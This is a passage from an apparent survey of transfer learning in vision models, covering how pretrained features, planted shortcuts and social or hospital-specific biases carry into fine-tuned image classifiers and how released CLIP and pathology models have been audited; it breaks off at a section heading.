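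A preference found in constructed data can reverse in natural images. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained on their constructed images favoured shape over texture, but they cite earlier work in which networks trained on ImageNet classified objects by texture rather than shape. The constructed images used ten shapes and small repeating patterns, which may have made shape unusually easy to extract. Their more general finding, that networks favour the features easiest to read from the untrained network, may still apply to photographs. Testing this requires labels for each feature in the photographs, so the test can cover only features that someone has thought of.

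## Experiments on reuse: what a pretrained model carries into a new task

In the experiments so far, one network learned one task. To study reuse, Mohamud and Brink gave Alice and Bob the same images with different labels, which let them control how closely the two tasks were related.

### Two digits side by side

Each image joins two digits. Alice trains her network to identify the left digit, and Bob adapts it to identify the right one. The digits come from either MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, which are harder to read. With probability β, the right digit has the same value as the left one, and otherwise its value is random, so the correlation between the two labels is exactly β.

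Bob can do well without reading his own digit. If Alice's network always names the left digit correctly and Bob simply copies its answer, he is right with probability

β + (1 − β)/10.

That is 10% at β = 0, 55% at β = 0.5 and 91% at β = 0.9.

Mohamud and Brink tested a fully connected network with two hidden layers and a convolutional network with six convolutional layers. When Bob retrained only the output layer, his accuracy rose steadily with β in both networks. At low β he did better with the convolutional network, which applies the same filters to the whole image, so the filters Alice trained for the left digit also process the right one.

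Retraining more layers improved Bob's accuracy, and it helped most when the two tasks had little in common. Mohamud and Brink suggest that if retraining only the last layers works badly, the tasks are probably unrelated. This would be a rough guide, because the result also depends on the architecture and on how hard Bob's task is.

They also used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a network's output by adding up gradients as the input changes from a black image to the actual one. At β = 0, Alice's convolutional network almost completely ignored the right half. Bob's version, which had a new output layer, responded to the right half but still relied heavily on the left, which was uninformative for his task. At β = 1, Alice's network used both halves.

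Alice had good reason to use both. The table shows her accuracy with the fully connected network, along with Bob's accuracy in a further test at β = 0:

| Left image (Alice) | Right image (Bob) | Alice, β = 0 | Alice, β = 1 | Bob, β = 0, right-half weights started at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 97.8% | 99.5% | 49% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 97.9% | 98.3% | 20% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 77.7% | 98.4% | 69% |
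| SVHN | SVHN | 78.9% | 88.2% | 19% |

In the third row, Alice's accuracy on house numbers rises by more than 20 points when a handwritten digit beside each one reveals the answer. The handwritten digit is both a shortcut for Alice and the feature that Bob needs.

### Why Bob beats chance on an unrelated task

At β = 0, Alice has no use for the right digit, yet on all four datasets Bob scored higher than the 10% one might expect. Mohamud and Brink's first explanation is that Alice's network started with random weights, and some of these still passed on information about the right half after training.

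Her training was too gentle to remove them. It ran for about 3,500 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.0005. A weight that received no gradient would have shrunk by less than 2%, according to the weight decay formula given earlier and allowing for momentum.

But leftover random weights cannot be the whole explanation. In the further test, Mohamud and Brink set all the weights on the right half to zero before Alice's training. Bob's accuracies, shown in the last column, were still similar to those he got when the weights started at random values. They point out that training itself moves the weights slightly away from zero, because Alice's network learns from small batches, and within each batch the right-hand digits correlate a little with her labels by chance.

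It is less clear why such small changes help Bob so much. Each update to the right-half weights is a weighted sum of right-hand images, so the weights may come to resemble blurred digits. Bob's new output layer can then amplify this weak signal. The size of the updates may also matter. On house numbers, Alice's network still misclassified about 22% of images, which kept its gradients larger. Bob's accuracy on handwritten digits was 69% in that case, compared with 49% when Alice's task was easy.

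More thorough training might leave a model with fewer features to reuse on a new task. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used images that join a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. It found signs that a network can lose even its initial random features when the digit alone is enough to classify every image.

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, explain mathematically why a network relies on its random starting weights to distinguish inputs unrelated to its training classes. They analysed a wide network with two layers of weights after a single training step on the first layer. Its features split into a random part from the starting weights and a part added by training. For each pair of training classes, the added part responds to one direction, roughly the difference between the two classes'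 average inputs. If two new inputs do not differ along any of these directions, only the random part can distinguish them.

This also suggests which new classes a two-class network will separate. Training pushes the features of two new classes further apart if the classes fall on opposite sides of Alice's boundary, and pulls them together if they fall on the same side. Yoo and colleagues analysed only one step of training, but they found a similar pattern in ordinary image networks, where adding related training classes made new classes easier to separate and adding unrelated ones did not.

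Mohamud and Brink's results with a network for cats and dogs are consistent with this. The network already separated camels from beds and cattle from beds, but not coffee from coins. When Bob retrained the output layer on between 1,348 and 3,680 photographs from Open Images, a large public collection, his accuracy improved on all three pairs and on a fourth, coffee and bread, with the largest gains on the two coffee pairs. The representation therefore contained some information about coffee and coins that Alice's output layer did not use.

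### Better at ImageNet, worse at everything else

Training choices that improve a network on its original task can make its features less useful for a new one. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each. They then trained linear probes on the frozen networks for eight other datasets, and separately fine-tuned all the weights.

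They also measured how tightly each network groups the images of a class. The measure, called class separation, is

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes)/(average distance overall),

where distance depends on the angle between two representations. R² is 0 if images of the same class are no closer together than other images, and 1 if each class has shrunk to a single direction.

The table gives five of the nine losses. The two right-hand columns show accuracy on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models:

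| Loss used on ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, linear probe | Cars, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Penalty on large outputs | 77.7% | 0.60 | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

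Label smoothing trains the network toward slightly less than full confidence in the right answer, and cosine softmax uses only the angles between representations and class weights. All of the eight alternatives to standard cross-entropy except squared error did significantly better on ImageNet, but all eight led to less accurate probes on most of the other datasets. The drop on Cars was unusually large. On CIFAR-10, switching to cosine softmax reduced the probe's accuracy by only 2.5 points.

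A likely reason is that the features that distinguish car models vary within ImageNet's classes. A loss that draws the images of a class together removes this variation, which is needed for classifying cars but not for classifying ImageNet. To test this, Kornblith and colleagues varied only the temperature of cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.24 to 0.77, and the probe's accuracy on cars fell from 62.9% to 25.7%. Accuracy on ImageNet rose at first but stopped improving at a temperature of about 0.04, while class separation continued to rise and the probes continued to get worse. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of losses, which could differ in many other ways.

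The penalty on large outputs has the same form as spectral decoupling. In tests by Pezeshki and colleagues, spectral decoupling made networks rely less on a shortcut. On ImageNet, the penalty made the frozen features less useful for other tasks. These results are compatible because a network can rely on a more balanced set of features to predict its training labels and still discard the variation within each class.

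Full fine-tuning removed nearly all of the difference, so Alice's choice of loss hardly matters to Bob if he can fine-tune the whole network. Averaged over the eight datasets, the best loss was 0.2 points better than standard cross-entropy, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the worst was 1.1 points worse. Kornblith and colleagues found that the losses affect only about the last third of the network, and fine-tuning changes those layers substantially.

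#### When tight classes help

Tighter classes help when the new task has the same classes as pretraining. The pet-breed dataset was the only one where slightly more class separation consistently helped, and 25 of its 37 breeds correspond directly to ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues also trained new output layers for ImageNet's own thousand classes, using 40,000 images that the networks had not trained on, and the networks with tighter classes did better. The researchers conclude that such networks are overfitted to the pretraining classes rather than to individual images.

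Later work supports and refines this finding. *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations* (Islam, 2021) also concluded that a model needs enough variation within its original classes to transfer well to a different domain. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* connects the finding to the "tunnel effect" hypothesis, which holds that a network's deeper layers compress its features and so make them less useful for unfamiliar data. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) cites evidence that collapse measured on the later task's data correlates with how well models transfer. Tight groups therefore help when they match Bob's labels and do harm when they match only Alice's.

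Kornblith and colleagues limited their claims to supervised training on moderately large datasets. A larger dataset with more detailed labels might preserve more variation, or simply include more of the classes Bob needs.

### A yellow square on the dogs

The opposite danger is that Bob inherits a feature he doesn't want. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman and colleagues tested this by introducing a shortcut into ImageNet. They added a small yellow square to some of the photographs in its 118 dog classes and left the labels unchanged. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset and adapted it to other datasets that didn't contain the square.

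To test the adapted network, the researchers added the square to new images and counted how many correct answers became wrong. A square can also cause errors by covering part of the picture, so they ran the same test on a network whose pretraining data had no squares.

When only the last layer was retrained, the planted square caused extra errors on every dataset tested. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not remove it. In a test on CIFAR-10, other architectures were less affected by the square than ResNet-18 after full fine-tuning, so the main results may overstate the problem for those networks. With only the last layer retrained, the effect appeared in all the architectures.

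Planting squares on more of the pretraining images made the original network more sensitive to them but had no clear effect on the adapted network's sensitivity. Squares on a small fraction of the images were enough to make the adapted network sensitive. Bob therefore cannot judge the risk from how common a shortcut was in Alice's data.

Salman and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by adding the square to Bob's training images at random, so that it no longer indicated any class. This worked with full fine-tuning, but some of the bias remained with frozen layers. This is probably because the frozen layers convert the square into the same kind of signal as a real dog, so the new last layer can't reduce the weight on that signal without losing information it needs.

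### People, faces and fences

A yellow square is an unusual shortcut, so the researchers repeated the test with features that occur naturally.

Researchers trained one network on photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They trained another on COCO photographs without people. They then trained both networks to classify cats and dogs using 970 new photographs, again without people. The network from the biased data remained highly sensitive to people, whether the researchers retrained only the last layer or every layer. This matches the span argument's prediction for a feature that never appears in the later data.

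The second test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, for the task of telling old faces from young ones. In the biased pretraining data, 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. The data used after pretraining came in three versions: women only, 80% women, and equal numbers of men and women. In each version, half of the men and half of the women were old, so gender gave no information about age. In all three versions, the network pretrained on the biased data still relied more on gender than one pretrained on balanced data, both with frozen layers and with full fine-tuning.

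The result for equal numbers of men and women is the most worrying, because Bob seems to have done everything right. Gender and age are uncorrelated in his 10,000 faces, and every weight in his network can change. But he trains for only about 200 steps. Alice also trained her network on the same task, so the features it used for age may already have mixed age with gender. Bob would then start with features that classify most of his faces correctly, so his training would have little error to use in correcting them.

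Salman and colleagues also looked for biases that nobody had planted. An ordinary ImageNet network tends to predict "chainlink fence" when an image contains a chain-like pattern, and "tennis ball" when it contains a round yellow shape. CIFAR-10 has neither class. They adapted the network to CIFAR-10, then laid these patterns over the test images. The adapted network's predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, whether they froze the pretrained layers or fine-tuned the whole network. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still spread its predictions almost evenly over the ten classes. The fence pattern had the same effect on networks adapted to datasets of birds, flowers, food and scenes.

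This shows that ordinary pretraining can leave a network sensitive to patterns that its new task never involves. The harm depends on how often such patterns occur when the network is in use, which the experiment did not measure. A fence drawn over a whole photograph is also a stronger cue than one in the background.

### When the fine-tuning data win

Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify celebrity faces by gender, which gave it strong gender features. They also trained three control networks to detect hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of each network on 1,024 faces to detect one of 11 other attributes, such as glasses or blond hair.

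They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without the attribute whom the network wrongly labels as having it. After fine-tuning, the gender network was more biased than the most biased control on four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and no more biased on the other seven.

The gender network passed on more bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when the attribute was harder to learn than gender. To compare how hard the two were to learn, Wang and Russakovsky trained a network on faces where gender and the attribute always agreed, then tested which it had learned better. Hermann and Lampinen set up the same kind of competition between shape, texture and colour. An inherited feature is thus most likely to survive fine-tuning if it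 would also have made a good shortcut for a new network. The estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 22 observations.

More fine-tuning data usually reduced the inherited bias. For earrings, the gender and control networks became equally biased at about 512 fine-tuning examples. For bags under the eyes, which are harder to detect and more strongly linked to gender, this took about 4,096. Both networks can still be biased at that point, because they can learn the correlation in the fine-tuning data.

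In one case, more data widened the gap between the gender network and its control. The researchers selected COCO images in which the objects were strongly linked to the gender of the people shown, and increased the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 10,000 images. They suggest that the data were so skewed that using gender continued to help. As in the clustered data of Lim and colleagues, adding examples in the same proportions does not correct a shortcut that those proportions make useful.

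#### Changing the proportions

Wang and Russakovsky therefore changed the proportions. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The starting network was MoCo, which had learned from images without labels. They fine-tuned it on sets of 1,024 faces with different shares of women, and kept the test set at 20%:

| Women among people with bags under their eyes, in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy measure (AUC) | Extra false positives for men |
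|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random face with the attribute than to a random face without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A shift from 20% to 30% cut the bias by about 40% with no visible loss of accuracy.

Changing the proportions this way requires collecting new faces. Giving more weight to the rarer faces already in the dataset also helped, but less. At a weighted share of 40%, the false positive rate was still 17 points higher for men than for women. With only 128 faces, the proportions had to change more to have a similar effect.

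The method also worked on objects. When the researchers fine-tuned a network pretrained on scenes to recognise chairs, raising the share of women from 20% to 40% reduced the difference in false positives from 2.4 points to 0.2 and left the AUC at 0.84.

These results support carefully selecting fine-tuning data, but they do not show that the bias came from pretraining. The original data for bags under the eyes were 80% male, so a network without inherited bias could have learned the same shortcut. The researchers also tried 11 proportions and compared them on the test condition. To choose a proportion in practice, Bob would need to know which feature was causing trouble and have labels for it.

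Wang and Russakovsky used the same approach to study a missing feature. They took categories with two subtypes, such as light hair, which can be blond or brown, and pretrained each network on only one subtype. After fine-tuning on 128 images, the AUC for a subtype was 0.124 lower on average if it had been left out of pretraining. With 1,024 images, the gap was 0.036. In 6 of the 12 cases they tested with 128 images, raising the omitted subtype's share of the category from 10% to 30% eliminated the gap.

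A test with household objects from around the world gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned on 128 photographs, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection, and the rest mainly from richer countries. A network pretrained on ImageNet recognised 8.4% of the Dollar Street objects, and one pretrained on a more diverse dataset recognised 13.1%. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, which meant about a dozen more photographs from that collection, brought the ImageNet network to 21.7%, a larger gain than the more diverse pretraining had given.

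### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. That is part of the answer, but Salman and colleagues also found bias after full fine-tuning. It matters at least as much whether the unwanted feature varies in Bob's data. Their results divide as follows:

| What Bob trains | Feature absent from his data | Feature present but unrelated to his label |
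|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | Bias remains (square, people, fence) | Bias remains (square, gender) |
| All layers | Bias remains, though weaker for the square | Removed for the square, remains for gender |

In their main experiments, Wang and Russakovsky finetune all the layers on data that contain both men and women. Reliance on gender then causes errors on some training examples, and the gradients from those errors reduce the reliance. A feature that is absent from the finetuning data causes no errors during training, so finetuning doesn't correct the network's response to it.

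More examples help if they include cases in which relying on the feature gives the wrong answer. In the hardest case Wang and Russakovsky plotted, 4,096 faces were enough. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but the fence bias survived full fine-tuning on them because none of the dataset's classes trains the network in how to treat fences.

The findings on gender and age still conflict. Salman and colleagues found inherited bias even after full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced faces, so the number of examples cannot explain the conflict. Besides the short training and the shared task, they used a smaller network and a different measure of bias. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

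#### Evidence from newer models

Newer studies use larger models, but most measure something slightly different. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions. They chose ten of these models with similar accuracy but different levels of social bias, and connected each to a language model that answers questions about images and writes captions. Across 28 comparisons, they found no significant correlation between a CLIP model's bias and the bias of the system built from it.

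This can be reconciled with the finding that frozen layers preserve bias, even though Ramos and colleagues froze both CLIP and the language model. They trained a small non-linear network between the two, starting with 558,000 captioned images, which gives much more room for correction than training a new last layer on a few thousand examples. The outputs of the ten connecting networks also became very similar, which the researchers think is because all ten had to fit the same language model.

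The test is also weak. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be significant, and the strongest was 0.61. And a correlation can detect only differences between models, so if all ten CLIP models shared a bias and passed it on equally, the correlation would be zero.

Pretraining can also reduce a bias. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from them. It found that these networks learn from ImageNet pretraining to rely somewhat on where things are in an image, and that some of this reliance carries over to later tasks. After fine-tuning, however, they relied on position slightly less than networks trained from scratch on the later task. This may be because pretrained networks start with useful features and so have less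 need of a shortcut.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. One of its 144 attention heads, the units that determine which image patches to combine, focused on the text in the corner instead of the lungs in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After full fine-tuning on X-rays, it still did so in 121 of those 123.

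The researchers describe this as a shortcut that fine-tuning may reinforce, but their own further test does not support that. When they switched off the head in a separately fine-tuned X-ray classifier, the diagnosis changed in 5% of the images, and no more often where the head had focused on text than elsewhere. Switching off two more heads gave the same pattern. They suggest that other parts of the network carry the same information, but it is equally possible that the classifier hardly uses the text. The head's behaviour barely changed during fine-tuning, but this does not show that the network relies on it.

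### Feature erosion

Even if Alice's network contains every feature Bob needs, his training can destroy them. Masarczyk, Trzciński and Ostaszewski (2023), in *On consequences of finetuning on data with highly discriminative features*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 until they classified every training image correctly. They then continued training on the same images, adding to each a small square whose colour indicated the class.

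Accuracy on ordinary test images, without squares, fell to chance, even though the networks' old features could still have classified every training image. The same thing happened when Masarczyk and colleagues continued training two ImageNet-pretrained networks on images from ten ImageNet classes with coloured squares added. They call this feature erosion.

The old features could still be present inside the network, but two further results suggest deeper damage:

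- The representations of ordinary images changed in almost every layer, and they occupied far fewer dimensions than before.
- When the researchers removed the squares and trained on ordinary images again, the network learned more slowly than a new network with random weights, and it reached a lower accuracy in the same time.

The second result matters more for reuse, because the pretrained network was a worse starting point than no pretraining at all. The damage may not be permanent, though. In Pawlak's experiments on critical learning periods, similar damage mostly disappeared after longer training at a high learning rate.

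Gradient starvation explains why the old features receive no gradient once the square predicts the label, but not why they disappear, since a feature without a gradient should stay as it is. Weight decay may be part of the reason, because it shrinks weights that the loss no longer maintains. The researchers continued training for 160 passes through the data with the same settings as before, much longer than typical fine-tuning. The large gradients from learning the square could also have overwritten weights that the old features used. The experiment does not separate these causes.

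Masarczyk and colleagues also varied the share of images with a square. A larger share caused more forgetting, but even a modest share caused some. They warn that medical images could also cause forgetting if scanner marks happen to correlate with the diagnosis. However, the squares in their experiment predicted the class perfectly, which real scanner marks rarely do.

#### Forgetting in transformers

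Masarczyk and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Studies of vision transformers have also found rapid forgetting, but they did not plant a cue, so they are not direct replications. *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning of Self-supervised ViTs without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Akbarian Bafghi, Harilal and colleagues, 2024) reports that a transformer lost more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet after ten steps of fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. Ten steps are far too few for weight decay to matter, so the new gradients must have caused this drop.

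*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images. Once the model had fitted the new data, it was less robust to changed conditions than a similar model pretrained on a much smaller dataset. Lower learning rates slowed the loss of robustness but did not prevent it.

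*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) tracked individual features in a small vision transformer as it learned a series of tasks from CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell. All the features remained active but contributed less and less to the representation, and the paper attributes most of the forgetting to this fading. Samanta and colleagues found that when a feature shrank in a similar way in small networks, a linear probe could no longer detect it but a non-linear probe could. If that holds for transformers, recovering a faded feature may take much less data than relearning it from scratch.

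## Audits of released vision and biomedical models

Salman and colleagues found that fence patterns from ImageNet still influenced a network adapted to CIFAR-10, and they could compare that network with one trained from scratch. An auditor of a large released model usually can't make that comparison, because retraining would cost too much and the developers may not have published the training data. The auditor can still choose the inputs, study the representation and adapt the model to new tasks, which is enough to show that the model relies on a feature. Showing why it does would require retraining with different data or a different method. Most claims about causes therefore rest on comparisons between released models that differ in several ways.

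### Why a model represents two images as similar

Models trained without labels do not output a class or diagnosis for an auditor to explain, so Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined why these models represent two images as similar. Their study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

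Their method, BiLRP, starts from the dot product Φ(x) · Φ(x′), where Φ(x) is the representation of image x. This is a sum with one term for each number in the representation. An older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), takes one such number and works backwards through the network. At each layer it divides the number among the units below in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a share. BiLRP combines the shares from the two images:

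BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′)).

The symbol ⊗ multiplies each pixel's share in one image by each pixel's share in the other, which gives every pair of pixels a score. In an invented example, a representation has two numbers, one for printed text and one for shadows on the lung. If two X-rays both have the values (3, 1), their similarity is 9 + 1 = 10, and 90% of it comes from the text.

Kauffmann and colleagues applied this to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. To imitate the start of the pandemic, they combined 535 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection, 342 of them positive, with 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all negative. A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's representations reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It classified every NIH image correctly but diagnosed COVID-19 in 40%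 of the negative images from the COVID-19 collection, a rough figure because the test set had only 25 of them. In the pairs of positive images shown in the paper, the similarity came from text-like annotations on the X-rays.

The later task's training data could also have caused these errors. All the positive images came from the newer collection and 94% of the negative ones from the NIH, so any feature that separated the two sources also helped predict the label and could serve as a shortcut. BiLRP shows that text already dominated the similarity before anyone trained the classifier, but not that a different representation would have prevented the false alarms.

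In a more controlled test with general-purpose models, the researchers trained linear classifiers to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish, then changed the test images. Barlow Twins, like SimCLR, learns from altered views of the same picture.

| Pretrained model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added to every image | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
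| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

BiLRP had shown that CLIP matched two garbage trucks by a printed logo in the corner. When the researchers removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%, and its ordinary accuracy did not fall. They changed nothing else in the model, so this is good evidence that the text features had lowered CLIP's accuracy when the logo was present.

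The fish result is difficult to interpret because photographs with people in them may be harder to classify. The supervised network also lost 2.0 points on them. SimCLR lost 1.6 points more than that, and Barlow Twins lost 5.5 more. Kauffmann and colleagues describe fish features as suppressed, but a linear classifier still named the right fish in at least three-quarters of these images, so it could use those features even if people contribute more to the similarity.

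Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects more to the training method than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from random crops, which tend to keep a person who is in the centre of the picture. CLIP learns to match images to captions, and text and faces help with this. Both explanations are plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

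Improving a detector's input images can expose a shortcut. PatchCore, a system for finding manufacturing defects, compares parts of a photograph with representations of flawless products from a pretrained network. When researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out jagged pixels, PatchCore's F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The score of a simpler detector that compares pixels directly fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and it missed 26% of defects instead of 4%. Both detectors had relied partly on fine pixel noise. With the new shrinking method, blurring the input before detection raised PatchCore's score to 0.96 and the simpler detector's to 0.93.

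### Animals against unusual backgrounds

CLIP can classify a picture without further training by choosing the caption, such as "A photo of a flamingo", whose representation best matches the picture's. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, used this method to test whether CLIP relies on backgrounds. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, contains about 13,000 natural photographs of 45 kinds of animal, which they labelled by background. They kept an animal only if one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the hard group. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

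Because the researchers chose the photographs by this model's failures, its own drop of 30 points overstates the problem. Its results on other models are more informative. The last column below divides the error rate on hard photographs by the error rate on easy ones:

| CLIP model, from smaller to larger | Training images | Easy | Hard | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used to choose the photographs) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 1.9 |
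| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9% | 48.7% | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 1.9 |

Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the drop in accuracy caused by an unusual background shrinks from 24 to 11 points as models get larger, and Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. But the unusual background nearly doubles the error rate of every model in the table. Larger models recognise animals better against any background, though it is less clear that they depend proportionally less on the background.

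Increasing the training data for a ViT-B/16 model from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Models trained on more carefully filtered collections had smaller drops, of 16.1 and 14.4 points. The small improvement from adding data fits the theories in which more data with the same proportions leaves a shortcut in place, although nobody in this test counted how often each animal appears on each background in the training images.

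Models trained on ImageNet had smaller drops than CLIP models, the reverse of the usual finding. This shows that backgrounds which mislead CLIP mislead ImageNet models less, but a dataset built from an ImageNet model's failures might favour CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resisted spurious cues better than linear classifiers but was much worse at handling text in images and ambiguous names such as "crane". Its test images included 50 known dataset-specific artefacts, so the choice of test may explain the conflict.

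Natural photographs are also hard to interpret because other things may change with the background. A bird on snow may have its winter plumage, and an animal in a tree may be partly hidden. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) addresses this by placing each of 33 kinds of object and animal on the same set of backgrounds.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal to test adaptation. In the training set, every image of one kind of bird might have a snow background and every image of a similar kind a grass background, while the test set reverses most of these pairings. The bird and the background then predict the training labels equally well, so the test result depends on which is easier to extract from the pretrained representation.

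### How a slide carries the mark of its hospital

In pathology, a shortcut of this kind can affect a diagnosis. Laboratories slice tissue thinly, stain it to make its structures visible, and scan it. Their procedures, stains and scanners differ, so the images vary in colour, intensity and other properties. These differences are unrelated to the patient's disease, but they can reveal which medical centre prepared the slide.

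Pathology foundation models are large networks that developers pretrain on small patches of tissue slides, mostly without labels, and later adapt to tasks such as detecting tumours. If one hospital contributes mostly malignant slides and another mostly benign ones, image features that identify the hospital become a shortcut for the later task.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly ten released models represent the centre. They took 2,000 patches from five centres and five cancer types, with several centres for each type. For each patch i, they found the 50 patches j with the most similar representations and calculated a robustness index:

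R = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = yᵢ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(cⱼ = cᵢ).

Here y is the cancer type and c is the centre, and 1(·) equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The index is above 1 if neighbours share the cancer type more often than they share the centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Among the others, UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

The index doesn't measure overall quality. In this dataset, two random patches share a cancer type about 21% of the time and a centre equally often, so a representation with no information would score about 1. Neighbours that share both cancer type and centre add to both sums and pull the ratio towards 1.

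A linear classifier shows more clearly what each representation contains. With Phikon-v2, it identified the centre of 99.3% of patches and the cancer type of 83.0%. With UNI2-h, the figures were 96.0% and 75.4%. Both figures were lowest for the same model, at 69.2% for centre and 48.6% for cancer type.

de Jong and colleagues then traced individual errors to the centre. They used a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours, so they could see which neighbours had caused a mistake. Suppose it labels a breast patch as colon. If the centre played no part, the colon patches responsible would come from the breast patch's own centre about a fifth of the time, since both tissues had five centres. With every model the share was higher. With Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours with the wrong label came from the same centre in more than 95% of cases. This explains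 the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier well, but a trained linear classifier could learn to give the centre less weight.

### Twenty models and a revised index

In a 2026 study, Kömen and colleagues extended the evaluation to 20 models and 34 centres. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, reports that the models' features identified the hospital with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue.

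Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, cite robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models, and a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. These scores use a different index from the ratio above:

index = A/(A + B),

where A counts neighbours with the same biology from another centre and B counts neighbours with different biology from the same centre. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that the two are equally common. A score of 0.877 corresponds to about seven neighbours of the first kind for each of the second. The correlation doesn't isolate the effect of data, because models with more data also tend to be larger and to have seen more varied slides. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites another study, based on rescanned slides, in which neither model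 size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted robustness.

The revised index has a weakness of its own. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that on Camelyon, a set of tumour and normal tissue, only 10–46% of patches had any neighbour that counted towards it. The other patches had no effect on the score, and which patches these were differed from model to model. They therefore gave every patch a margin:

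margin = (d_B − d_A)/(d_B + d_A).

Here d_A is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same biology from another centre, and d_B is the average distance to the five nearest with different biology from the same centre. A negative margin means that the centre outweighs the biology. Across the 20 models tested, the median margin ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and the share of patches with negative or zero margins ranged from 9% to 99%. Four models covered nearly the whole range of medians but all identified tumours with about 97% accuracy, so a test of diagnostic accuracy on familiar centres would not have distinguished them.

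### Why the signature survives pretraining

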